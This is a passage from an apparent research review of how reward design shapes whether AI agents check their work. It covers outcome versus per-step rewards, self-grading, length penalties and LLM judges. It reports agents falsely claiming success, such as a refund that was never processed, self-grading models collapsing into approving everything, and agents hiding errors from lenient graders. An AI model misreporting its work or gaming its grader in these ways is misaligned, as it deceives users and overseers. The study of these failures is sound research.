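The researchers tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. The prompts told the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. In some runs, before each action, the models also wrote a line listing the answers they still considered possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The simulator calculated the exact posterior, the probability of each answer given everything the model had observed. The researchers called the evidence sufficient when the most likely answer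 had a probability of at least 95%.

They then looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own line still named several answers. Before training, the models answered anyway on 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The models had often recognised that the question was open, so being unaware of their uncertainty does not explain the early answers.

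A reminder did little to help. The test software held back each agent's first answer and asked it once to check whether the evidence identified the answer. On the three tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the untrained models gathered more evidence in only 2 to 17% of these cases and repeated their answer in the rest.

### Results of training with an outcome reward

The researchers trained the models on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the tabletop tasks, Minesweeper and a search for a key in a row of rooms. They tested the models on new games from this set and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture up to 35 times to find out what the picture shows. In RoboQuest, it searches and inspects objects in simulated kitchens.

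Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) scored only the outcome. An attempt received a reward of 0.999ᵗ if it ended in the right answer after t steps, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, along with the results of two methods that also score individual turns.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
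| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Outcome reward, PPO | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Outcome reward plus a judge of stated beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| Reward for each action, from the exact posterior | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and PPO by 5.1 points. GRPO's drop came entirely from the two unfamiliar benchmarks. On the tasks used in training, GRPO raised accuracy slightly, mostly because Qwen3.5-4B improved by 6 points.

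The effect on early answers was similarly uneven. On the tabletop tasks, GRPO reduced the share of turns on which Qwen3.5-4B answered with insufficient evidence from 45% to 25%. The share stayed at 77% for Qwen3-VL-4B and changed little for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 87% to 89%. The outcome reward therefore taught one model to look for longer, and it did not generally train the models to look less on these tasks.

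### Whether another look was worth its cost

Under the reward formula for the cups, an agent that has lifted two cups earns more on average by lifting a third than by guessing. An immediate guess has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.999², or about 0.499, while lifting a third cup and then answering correctly earns 0.999³, or about 0.997. The extra lift reduces the reward for a correct answer by 0.1% but doubles the chance of earning it. Under this rule, a look that settles the question is worthwhile unless the agent is already more than 99.9% sure.

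The models could have earned much more reward by looking longer, even though they misread some of what they see, which may make another look less useful to them than to a perfect observer. After the training that scored each action, they found the cylinder in 69.8% of games, compared with 35.0% before training. They took about three steps per game on the tabletop tasks, so their average outcome reward after the discount would have been about 0.70, twice what the untrained models would have earned. Across all the HiddenGames tasks, they took about eight steps, for which the discount reduces the reward by less than 1%.

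Looking before answering did not help in every task. In Minesweeper, revealing a square can set off a mine and end the game, so looking can make a right answer impossible. After the per-action training, the models solved 0.2% of Minesweeper games, down from 1.3%. In the search for the key, few of their steps revealed anything, and accuracy barely changed. But on tasks like the cups, where looking is safe and informative, answering early did not maximize the reward, and the models did it because they had failed to learn a better strategy.

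### Lucky guesses and credit for each step

Lucky guesses can obscure the benefit of looking because they earn the full outcome reward. For example, after lifting two cups in each of eight attempts, an agent might guess in seven of them and, in the other, lift a third cup and answer correctly. If four of the seven guesses are right, five attempts succeed. If we ignore the tiny discount, GRPO gives the four lucky guesses and the careful attempt the same advantage, +0.77 each, and gives each of the three failures −1.29.

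The unlucky guesses partly correct this. The advantages of all seven guesses add up to −0.77, so training still favours the third lift. Lucky guesses therefore make the training signal weaker and noisier, but on average they don't reverse its direction as long as careful attempts end in right answers. The signal can reverse when an agent misreads what it finds. If the careful attempt in this example named the wrong cup, its advantage would be −1, and the advantages of the guesses would add up to +1.

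The two earlier lifts get unreliable credit too, since GRPO reinforces them before a lucky guess and discourages them before an unlucky one.

The differences between the models fit this account. After the per-action training, Qwen3.5-4B gave the right answer in 86.6% of the tabletop games in which it answered with sufficient evidence, compared with 55.6% and 52.3% for the other two models. It was also the only model that GRPO taught to look longer on these tasks. However, it had looked more often from the start, averaging 0.8 steps per tabletop game compared with 0.3 and 0.1, so training also had more looking to reinforce. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this head start from the effect of using evidence better.

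After 50 updates, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups contained no successful attempt and so gave no learning signal. Training was also short, at 50 updates compared with thousands of steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These agents might have learned to look before answering if they had trained longer with the outcome reward, although their success on the training tasks showed no sign of rising.

### Scoring the choice to look

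The alternative method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), scores each action against the evidence available when the agent took it. The simulator lists every possible hidden answer and removes those the observations contradict. A program called the teacher then compares the value of answering with the value of gathering more evidence. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have chosen the same action.

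With two cups remaining, the teacher values an immediate answer at log 0.5, or −0.693. It applies a 2% penalty for a further step, so it values another lift at log 0.98, or −0.020. It then divides the difference by 0.1 to sharpen its preference, giving answering a log-probability of about −6.73. Splitting that probability between two equally likely cups subtracts another 0.69. Naming cup 4 therefore receives a reward of −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there, while lifting either cup receives almost exactly zero.

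During training, the model generates 32 possible turns from the same history, and the algorithm compares their rewards. This removes the noise that would come from starting with different evidence or from rewarding luck.

After this training, the models answered on 0.1 to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several answers in their own line. They answered with sufficient evidence in 51% of HiddenGames episodes, compared with 8% for the untrained models. The rate was 12% compared with 0.4% in Pro-Worlds, and 74% compared with 36% in RoboQuest. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so evidence there counts as sufficient once the agent has met all of the task's evidence requirements.

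The trained models improved because they stopped later, and their individual steps were about as informative as before. On the five HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, accuracy rose by 18.1 points. Answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, but lower accuracy at the same level of evidence subtracted 8.5.

Rewarding accurate statements of belief did not have the same effect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for its belief line alone, the model's accuracy stayed at about 25% on HiddenGames and fell from 34.0% to 19.7% on RoboQuest. The successful reward did not depend on the belief line. Rewarding a model for describing its uncertainty correctly is therefore not enough to make it look for the missing information.

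The method in the table that judged stated beliefs had a different weakness. Its judge was a language model that knew the hidden answer and rewarded true claims. When two cups remained possible, it could reward a model for claiming that the cylinder was under cup 4 if that happened to be true. Models trained this way improved by 7.9 points on average, but still gave 56 to 83% of their answers too early.

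RLVB also produced some empty checks. Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes took another step after its belief line had narrowed to one answer. On the cups task, it lifted the cup it had already named in 46 of 48 such steps. Across the tabletop tasks, these extra steps rarely corrected a wrong belief, and the model named the same wrong answer afterwards in 66% of cases. The trained models also ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without any answer, compared with 7% before training.

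These results make it harder to infer from an agent's behaviour which reward produced it. An agent can skip a useful look even when its grader is accurate and looking carries almost no penalty. A stricter grader would not have helped on the cups task, because the existing one already rejected every wrong answer. Comparing actions taken on the same evidence did help, but it requires a training environment whose rules let a program calculate the posterior.

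### A judge that learns when to probe

*VeriCUA* applies reinforcement learning to a similar choice in computer use. A trained judge reads the record and latest screenshots of another agent's attempt, and writes a short list of conditions for success. It can give a verdict immediately or send a separate model, the probe, to inspect the live screen. For example, the screenshots may not show whether a setting is off, but the program's options menu would. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

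The table gives the judge's reward for each outcome.

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Probing lowers the reward for a correct verdict but also reduces the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a probe would settle the question, giving the judge an expected reward of 0.7. An immediate verdict has an expected reward of 0.49 if the judge is 70% sure and 0.83 if it is 90% sure, so it should probe in the first case but not the second. The break-even point is about 82%. If the reward depended only on correctness, with no penalty for probing, the judge would have no reason to stop early.

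The softer penalty also creates a small incentive to probe even when the probe reveals nothing. A judge that is 50% sure has an expected reward of 0.15 if it gives a verdict immediately, and 0.20 if it probes, learns nothing and then guesses. This incentive disappears once the judge is more than about 57% sure.

The researchers built the decision whether to probe into the reward because they could not compare several verdicts on the same final state. Running the agent again may not reproduce that state, and probing can alter it. Training therefore compares verdicts across different final states, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular probe was necessary.

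The training still improved the judge. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, a judge with 4 billion parameters initially agreed with a program's test of the result 73.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.4% after the judge learned from examples of successful verification, and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. It fell to 74.1% when the trained judge was not allowed to probe. With probing allowed, the trained judge averaged 74.1% agreement across desktop, mobile and web benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples, and its probes used roughly half as many tokens.

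The researchers then used the trained judge's verdicts to train another agent. The share of tasks that agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With an untrained judge, it rose to 45.7%, only four fewer of the 280 tasks. During this training, the trained judge requested probes in 4.3% of cases, compared with 5.7% for the untrained one, yet its verdicts were more accurate.

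*VeriCUA* provides evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model when looking is worthwhile. But the judge examines another agent's work and gets the same reward for correctly reporting a failure as for correctly reporting a success, so the experiment doesn't test the conflict of interest an agent faces when it has to report its own failures.

### When a model's own verdict sets its reward

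The conflict is greatest when one model both does the work and grades it. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Soft-SVeRL* with Cohere's Command R7B model. The model answered prompts with explicit requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points. Another model had already turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B judged its own answers against the checklist, and its verdicts determined the reward.

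Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this to "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every answer on every point. The model uses the same parameters to write answers and to judge them, so training can reinforce either better answers or more lenient judging, both of which raise the reward.

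In this case, the model still answers every question on the list, but its verdict no longer depends on the work. In terms of the checking model, the chance that the grader catches a false claim falls towards zero, and so does the value of a genuine check.

A comparison with a fixed judge suggests that the main problem was that the judge could change. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began, so this weak judge gave no useful guidance but did not cause a collapse. The comparison is only approximate because the two runs had different lengths.

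Dash and colleagues tried several ways to stabilise self-grading:

- They sampled several verdicts on each point, to reduce random errors.
- They trained the model's judging on examples with known correct verdicts.
- They added examples from the model's current answers when most of its repeated verdicts agreed.
- They penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed at least one point on the checklist.

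The model scored 74.8% on IFEval with three verdicts per point, known examples and a strong penalty. Weakening the penalty raised the score to 75.6%, since too strong a penalty can also suppress correct approvals. Adding examples from current answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts instead of three raised it to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse over 400 steps.

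The gains were also small compared with those from a separate judge. Command R7B scored 82.4% after 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model whose parameters stayed fixed, as the judge. The best self-graded run also needed correct verdicts from outside the model, which came with the examples that anchored its judgement.

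## Length penalties and compute budgets

Even a grader that never makes a mistake can discourage checking if the developer also penalizes the model for the tokens it uses. Developers have practical reasons to penalize length. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that long reasoning costs more to run, delays the answer and makes products worse to use. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a correctness reward does nothing to limit length, because a right answer gets the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, cite reasoning models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3.

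### The price of a check

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of length penalty in which a right answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer earns 0. Length is measured in tokens, and γ is a small number.

Suppose the length penalty is γ = 0.0001 per token, and a model that has written a 1,000-token answer could use another 300 tokens to check it. A right answer earns 0.90 without the check and 0.87 with it. The check would reveal any error, and the model can fix half of the errors it finds.

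If the first answer has a 95% chance of being right, skipping the check earns an average reward of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Checking raises the chance of a right answer to 97.5%, but earns 0.975 × 0.87, or about 0.848. If the first answer has a 70% chance of being right, skipping earns 0.630 and checking earns about 0.740. The two options earn the same average reward when the first answer has about a 94% chance of being right.

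The penalty therefore removes checks where errors are rare, which can be a sensible way to save tokens. At 95% accuracy, the model would use 12,000 tokens on checks for every error it repaired, compared with 2,000 at 70%. With γ = 0.0001, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the reward for one right answer. A developer who would accept that exchange rate in practice should be content with a model that skips the check at 95%.

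A model shortens its responses too much when γ overstates the value of tokens relative to the harm from errors. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B was trained with a deduction of 0.005 per token, so using 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a right answer. After 50 training steps, the average response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward on these problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. Responses of 78 tokens leave little room for checking, so the model probably cut steps it needed to solve the problems. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports a similar "length collapse" in Qwen2.5-7B, whose responses shortened drastically while the reward kept rising.

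### What the models cut

Most experiments with length penalties count tokens, but Xiang and colleagues also counted signs of checking. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with a length penalty that was larger on problems the model usually solved. Its responses became 51% shorter, while phrases such as "check" and "verify" fell by 66%, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response, so the model cut checking more than it cut text in general. Signs of backtracking such as "wait" fell from 34.9 to 13.3 per response, and phrases that suggest exploration, such as "what if", fell by 48%.

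Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, going from 81% to 80%, and it rose slightly on two harder benchmarks. However, the tests cut off every response at 4,096 tokens. The original model's responses to AIME problems averaged 3,906 tokens, so many probably never reached an answer. The comparison therefore does not show that the lost checks would have been useless to a model with enough tokens to finish.

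*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured tokens and accuracy but not self-checking. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A penalty on the length of the whole attempt shortened the model's reasoning by 56% on average across five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.5% on MATH-500, but the average over all five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 48.6%, mainly because of a gain on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

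Li and colleagues attribute the loss on MATH-500 to indiscriminate cutting. Their alternative divides the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and measures how much each chunk raises the model's probability of giving the known correct answer. The penalty falls mostly on the chunks that raise it least. This shortened the reasoning by 64% and raised average accuracy to 53.4%. Spreading the penalty evenly gave the same accuracy with longer reasoning, so targeting unhelpful chunks saved tokens but did not further improve accuracy.

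Under this scoring, a check that confirms a right answer looks like waste because it barely changes the answer's probability, even though the model could not have known the result before checking. *SmartThinker* (2025), which also scores individual steps, similarly notes that many reflective steps are short and add little to the estimated score, yet can stop a model from committing to a fragile solution. Without a safeguard for such steps, its model used far fewer markers of reflection and became less able to revise or verify its conclusions.

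*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also uses a penalty that depends on hindsight. The penalty equals the share of the response that comes after the first right answer, so a model loses reward for checking a right answer but not for a check that leads it to correct a wrong one. In the example above, the 300-token check would make up 23% of a 1,300-token response. A model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.70 on average by skipping the check and about 0.69 by running it, so this rule discourages a check that was still worthwhile under the simpler penalty. After an 8,000-token answer, the same check would deduct only 0.036 and would be worthwhile if the model's chance of being right were below about 93%.

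Qwen3-8B, trained with this reward after preparatory fine-tuning, used about 5,900 tokens per response instead of 8,300, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B used 40% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The training problems were all mathematical, but responses also became shorter on coding and general knowledge questions. Penalising checking on some tasks can therefore make a model check less on others.

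### Penalties for reflection

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, directly penalised signs of checking. Their method, ARLCP, counts reflection words such as "verify", "check" and "wait". A right answer earns 1 minus a deduction of up to 0.2. The deduction grows with the number of reflection words and the length of the response, each compared with other right answers to the same problem. Reflection words can account for up to 0.05 of the deduction in a response with at most 40 of them, 0.10 with 41 to 80, and 0.15 with more than 80. Length accounts for the rest.

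The tests covered two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on five mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 53% shorter and its average accuracy was 5.8 percentage points higher. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses were 35% shorter and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Reflection words also became less common. On one problem, the larger model used 9,713 tokens and 115 reflection words before training, and 1,479 tokens and 8 reflection words afterward. It reached the same answer and still double-checked its steps before finishing.

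The reflection penalty also raised accuracy more than the length penalty did. When Yu and colleagues trained the smaller model with the reflection penalty alone, accuracy rose by 5.6 points and length fell by 30%, compared with 1.4 points and 58% for the length penalty alone. Much of the reflection in these small models was apparently useless, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that re-examining an answer seldom changes it.

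ARLCP's way of adapting to difficulty is questionable, though. Yu and colleagues observed that wrong answers to AIME problems contained more reflection words than right ones, and concluded that excessive reflection traps models in unproductive reasoning. But a hard problem can cause both more reflection and more errors. ARLCP raises the weight on reflection as the count rises, so it penalises reflection most on hard problems, where there are the most errors to catch. The list of reflection words also includes "but" and "however", so a model could lower its count by rephrasing its reasoning without checking any less.

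Comparing a trained model with its untrained version can also hide how much a penalty reduces accuracy, because training on mathematics usually raises accuracy anyway. A better comparison is with the same model trained for correctness alone. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a method that shortens responses and gives less credit to reasoning after the first right answer. Peng and colleagues compared a plain length penalty with their revised version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks in each experiment, with average token counts in brackets.

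| Experiment | Before training | Trained for correctness alone | Trained with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 69.3% (7,591) | 71.3% (7,263) | 71.1% (4,656) |
| Tan and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0% (9,048) | 57.2% (7,864) | 56.1% (5,510) |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, plain penalty | 65.0% (6,612) | 68.1% (6,061) | 64.6% (4,747) |
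| Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, revised penalty | 65.0% (6,612) | 68.1% (6,061) | 68.5% (4,908) |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepScaleR, plain penalty | 72.5% (4,522) | 72.5% (4,182) | 68.3% (2,981) |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepScaleR, revised penalty | 72.5% (4,522) | 72.5% (4,182) | 72.2% (3,095) |

The more selective penalties saved between a fifth and a third of the tokens and changed accuracy by about a point or less, while the plain penalty lowered accuracy by about four points. Peng and colleagues counted only tokens, but Tan and colleagues also report that redundant steps fell by more than half. They counted these steps from self-reflection words and changes of approach after the first right answer. Under their definition, every check of a right answer is inefficient.

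### How mixing length and correctness distorts training

Peng and colleagues trace the damage from the plain penalty to the way group scoring combines length with correctness. Let s be the share of attempts in a group that are right, and L the average length of those right attempts. Before any division by the standard deviation, a right attempt of length ℓ has the advantage

(1 − s) − γ(ℓ − sL).

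The formula compares ℓ with sL, which is smaller than the fair benchmark, L, whenever some attempts fail. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with lengths of 1,000 and 1,300 tokens. Their average is 1,150 tokens, but the formula compares each with a quarter of that, 287.5. The 1,000-token attempt loses advantage for being long even though it is the shorter of the two correct attempts.

This distortion lowers the advantages of both right attempts equally. With γ = 0.0001 they are 0.68 and 0.65, compared with 0.75 each without a penalty. The gap between them is still 0.03, the penalty for the extra 300 tokens. The distortion weakens the incentive to be right but leaves the preference for the shorter attempt unchanged.

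A fixed γ also gives the model little to gain from solving problems that require long reasoning. When γ is 0.0001, a correct answer that needs 8,000 tokens gets a reward of only 0.2. The revised method compares lengths only among correct attempts and multiplies the length penalty by s, so the penalty is weak on problems the model rarely solves.

However, the plain penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest benchmark. DeepScaleR's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as its responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 3.6 points. This is probably because Peng and colleagues used GRPO for the plain penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies tiny differences in length when every attempt is right.

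Yu and colleagues provide evidence for this by training the smaller model on the same ARLCP reward with different algorithms. Under GRPO, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and length by 65%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points under an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Results from Xiang and colleagues, who trained with GRPO, also support this. Their printed formula deducts only about 0.0003 from a 3,000-token answer to a problem the model always solves, yet that deduction was apparently enough to halve the length of the responses. A developer who sets γ by deciding how much reward to deduct per token may therefore discourage checking much more strongly than intended.

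### Hard limits

A hard limit lowers the reward only when an attempt runs past it. If such an attempt scores zero, a check early in a short attempt doesn't reduce the reward, but a check near the limit could lose all of it. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer and a check would raise this to 85%. The check lowers the expected reward if it has more than about an 18% chance of pushing the attempt past the limit. If the check would instead raise the model's confidence from 95% to 97.5%, the threshold is below 3%.

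Tan and colleagues gave overlong attempts a score of −1, below the 0 for a wrong answer, because about 10% of their model's responses ran too long because of repetition. This penalty lowers the 70% threshold from 18% to 8%. It can also lead training to reinforce wrong answers that are submitted within the limit. If four of eight attempts are wrong and the other four run past the limit, the wrong ones get a positive advantage, so Tan and colleagues capped the advantage of wrong answers at zero.

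Gentler limits reduce what a model loses by running long. *Correct, Concise and Complete* tests a reward that begins to fall at 8,000 tokens, before a cutoff at 10,000. *SIRI* (2025) describes methods that make the model stop thinking and answer when it reaches the limit, so it can still answer even if it hasn't finished checking its work.

Some evidence suggests that hard limits teach models to stop early. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that ThinkPrune limits the length of training attempts directly instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with progressively stricter limits, allowing it up to 32,768 tokens per response. It used 5,250 on average, compared with 9,775 for the original model, so its responses stayed shorter even when it had plenty of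 room. Average accuracy stayed at 47.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.0 and 3.1 points on the two AIME sets.

When Peng and colleagues trained the same model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, its responses on AIME 2025 averaged 8,879 tokens, down from 12,158 but still well above the limit. These comparisons counted only tokens, so the missing text may or may not have been checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened suddenly when DeepSeek doubled the limit, which is weaker evidence that the limit affects response length.

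A fixed length target lets the model adapt even less to a problem's difficulty. The L1 method puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it. Xiang and colleagues found that one model trained this way used about 3,000 tokens on easy and hard problems alike, so it had no extra tokens for checking its work on the problems where it made the most errors.

Agents in training face similar limits on the number of steps they can take and the amount of text that fits in their context window. An end-to-end test of the game maker, for instance, could take dozens of steps. If an agent gets a reward only if it submits before its steps run out, testing late risks losing the reward for work that may already be good enough. The risk is smaller if the grader runs hidden tests on whatever files exist when the steps run out. The ThinkPrune experiments make it plausible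 that step limits teach agents to stop testing early, but they do not establish it, because they involved mathematics. If such a habit can persist after the limit is gone, it might help explain why some users report agents citing time limits that do not exist.

### Expensive checks and unwelcome results

A length penalty lowers the reward for checking because checks make the output longer, but it doesn't penalize finding an error. Once a check has revealed an error, the agent still earns more by repairing it than by leaving it, and a reliable grader gives no reward for hiding it. In the checking model, the penalty raises the cost c but adds no visible-failure penalty. It should therefore discourage long checks and checks that rarely lead to a repair, whether or not a failed check would make the agent look bad. If the developer ran the tests automatically and didn't penalize the agent for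 their length, an agent under this pressure alone would have every reason to use the results.

But the two pressures can reinforce each other. Suppose the grader in the opening example accepts 80% of wrong answers, and the model hides any error it cannot repair. If the first answer has a 70% chance of being right, skipping the check gives an expected reward of 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846, and checking gives 0.97 × 0.87, or about 0.844. Under the reliable grader, the same check raised the expected reward by 0.11. A lenient grader removes most of the gain from repairs, so a small length penalty is enough to make skipping the better policy.

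## What graders reward when they read transcripts

The argument holds only if graders often accept false completion claims (a high u in the checking model) and also mark agents down for failures that appear in the transcript (the visible-failure penalty, v). A grader can do one without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

Little is publicly known about the graders that large AI companies use in training, so researchers test off-the-shelf language models as judges instead. They give the models finished attempts, ask whether the agent succeeded, and compare the answers with a more reliable test. These studies can show how a judge scores a false claim, but not whether companies train agents with similar judges or what an agent would learn from one.

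### False claims in customer service and personal apps

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim success when the state of the system shows otherwise. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. The larger of the study's two collections contains 9,876 attempts by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A program compares the final database with the state the task required, and 1,730 attempts failed this test.

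Advani sorted the failures by checking each agent's closing message for two kinds of phrases: claims of success, such as "successfully", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". An attempt counted as a false success if the message contained only claims, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. This method matched human labels for 91.5% of the 200 failures that people labeled.

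| Domain | Failed attempts | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Before making a false claim, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

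Telecom differs from the other domains because the simulated customer can verify the state independently. Advani treats the low rate there only as an observation, since it comes from a single domain with 15 false successes. The rate may be low because agents are more honest when someone can contradict them, or because a customer who says the phone still doesn't work gives the agent the evidence a check would have provided.

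The second collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label does not depend on their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had an entry. Advani left out attempts without an entry and two agent designs that never write "fail". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all more than two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

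### How well judges recognise false claims

Advani then asked five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) to judge about 300 of the tau2-bench attempts. One prompt included the whole conversation. The others removed either the closing message or everything the agent wrote to the customer, added a checklist, or asked for a turn-by-turn review. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani combined into a failure score between 0 and 1.

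The study measures judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best of the 25 combinations of judge and prompt was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, at 0.64, and five scored below 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 even when given the task's full specification, including the expected actions. With about 200 attempts in each comparison, chance can move the figure by about 0.04, so small differences between prompts mean little.

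The transcripts contained usable signs of failure. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If it were used as a grader in training, an agent could easily fool it by learning to change its wording.

The judges did even worse when they compared false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge scoring only completion should give them similar failure scores, for an AUROC of about 0.5. The measured AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.30, meaning the judge rated the honest failure as worse in roughly 70 to 82% of random pairs. For the three judges that Advani examined more closely, attempts with completion phrases scored 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than attempts with admissions. If a group of attempts contained both a false success and an honest failure, a training grader with this tendency would usually reinforce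 the false claim, as the first premise of the argument requires.

These groups consist of different conversations, so wording may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 attempts that had contained an explicit admission of failure, so wording alone made a difference in about a quarter of them.

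Advani also reports that judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but that test compared only false successes with honest failures. A judge that correctly rejected every attempt could score 0.5, so the figure does not measure how often judges accept false claims.

### Acceptance rates for newer judges

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives acceptance rates for more recent judges on two kinds of work. Without running the code, the judges read changes that 35 agents had proposed for 250 real software issues. They also read whole customer-service conversations, including tool results, from an earlier version of tau2-bench.

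The table applies these rates to the checking model's worked example, in which 70% of first attempts are correct, the agent can repair 30% of errors, and each check subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff. Reporting a failure earns no reward, visible failures carry no penalty, and correct work earns an average reward equal to the judge's acceptance rate, rather than a guaranteed 1. The last two columns show the value of checking.

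| Judge and task | Accepts right work | Accepts failed work | Honest agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, code | 90% | 66% | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5 mini, code | 87% | 66% | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| GPT-6 Sol, code | 78% | 40% | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 mini, customer service | 81% | 57% | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| GPT-6 Sol, customer service | 21% | 7% | −0.01 | +0.003 |

The graders in all five rows penalise honest checking and slightly favour checking in which the agent hides errors it cannot repair. A strict grader makes honest checking worthwhile only if it also recognises good work. GPT-6 Sol, in the last row, caught 93% of failed conversations but also rejected 79% of successful ones, so an agent that repaired an error would seldom have been rewarded for it.

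Some of the accepted code may have been correct even though it failed the projects' own tests, which Li used as the reference. A separate model's assessment contradicted the test result for 23% of the failed changes that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the average acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

On the same issues, judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. A fixed grader might therefore catch fewer errors as training improves an agent, although Li compared different published agents rather than following one through training.

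Confident messages did not cause these errors. In a randomised test with 21 of the agents, Li showed each judge either the code change alone or the change together with the agent's final message. Adding the message shifted the rates at which the three judges accepted failed changes by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none of which is distinguishable from zero. The judges had missed faults in the code itself. An agent's claims may influence judges more in customer service, where much of the evidence is conversation.

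A judge's leniency also depends partly on its design. Rosset and colleagues built a judge for computer-using agents that accepts few failed attempts as successes. It gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, and it scores each attempt both with and without the relevant screenshots to expose claims that are inconsistent with them.

### Judges that see every step

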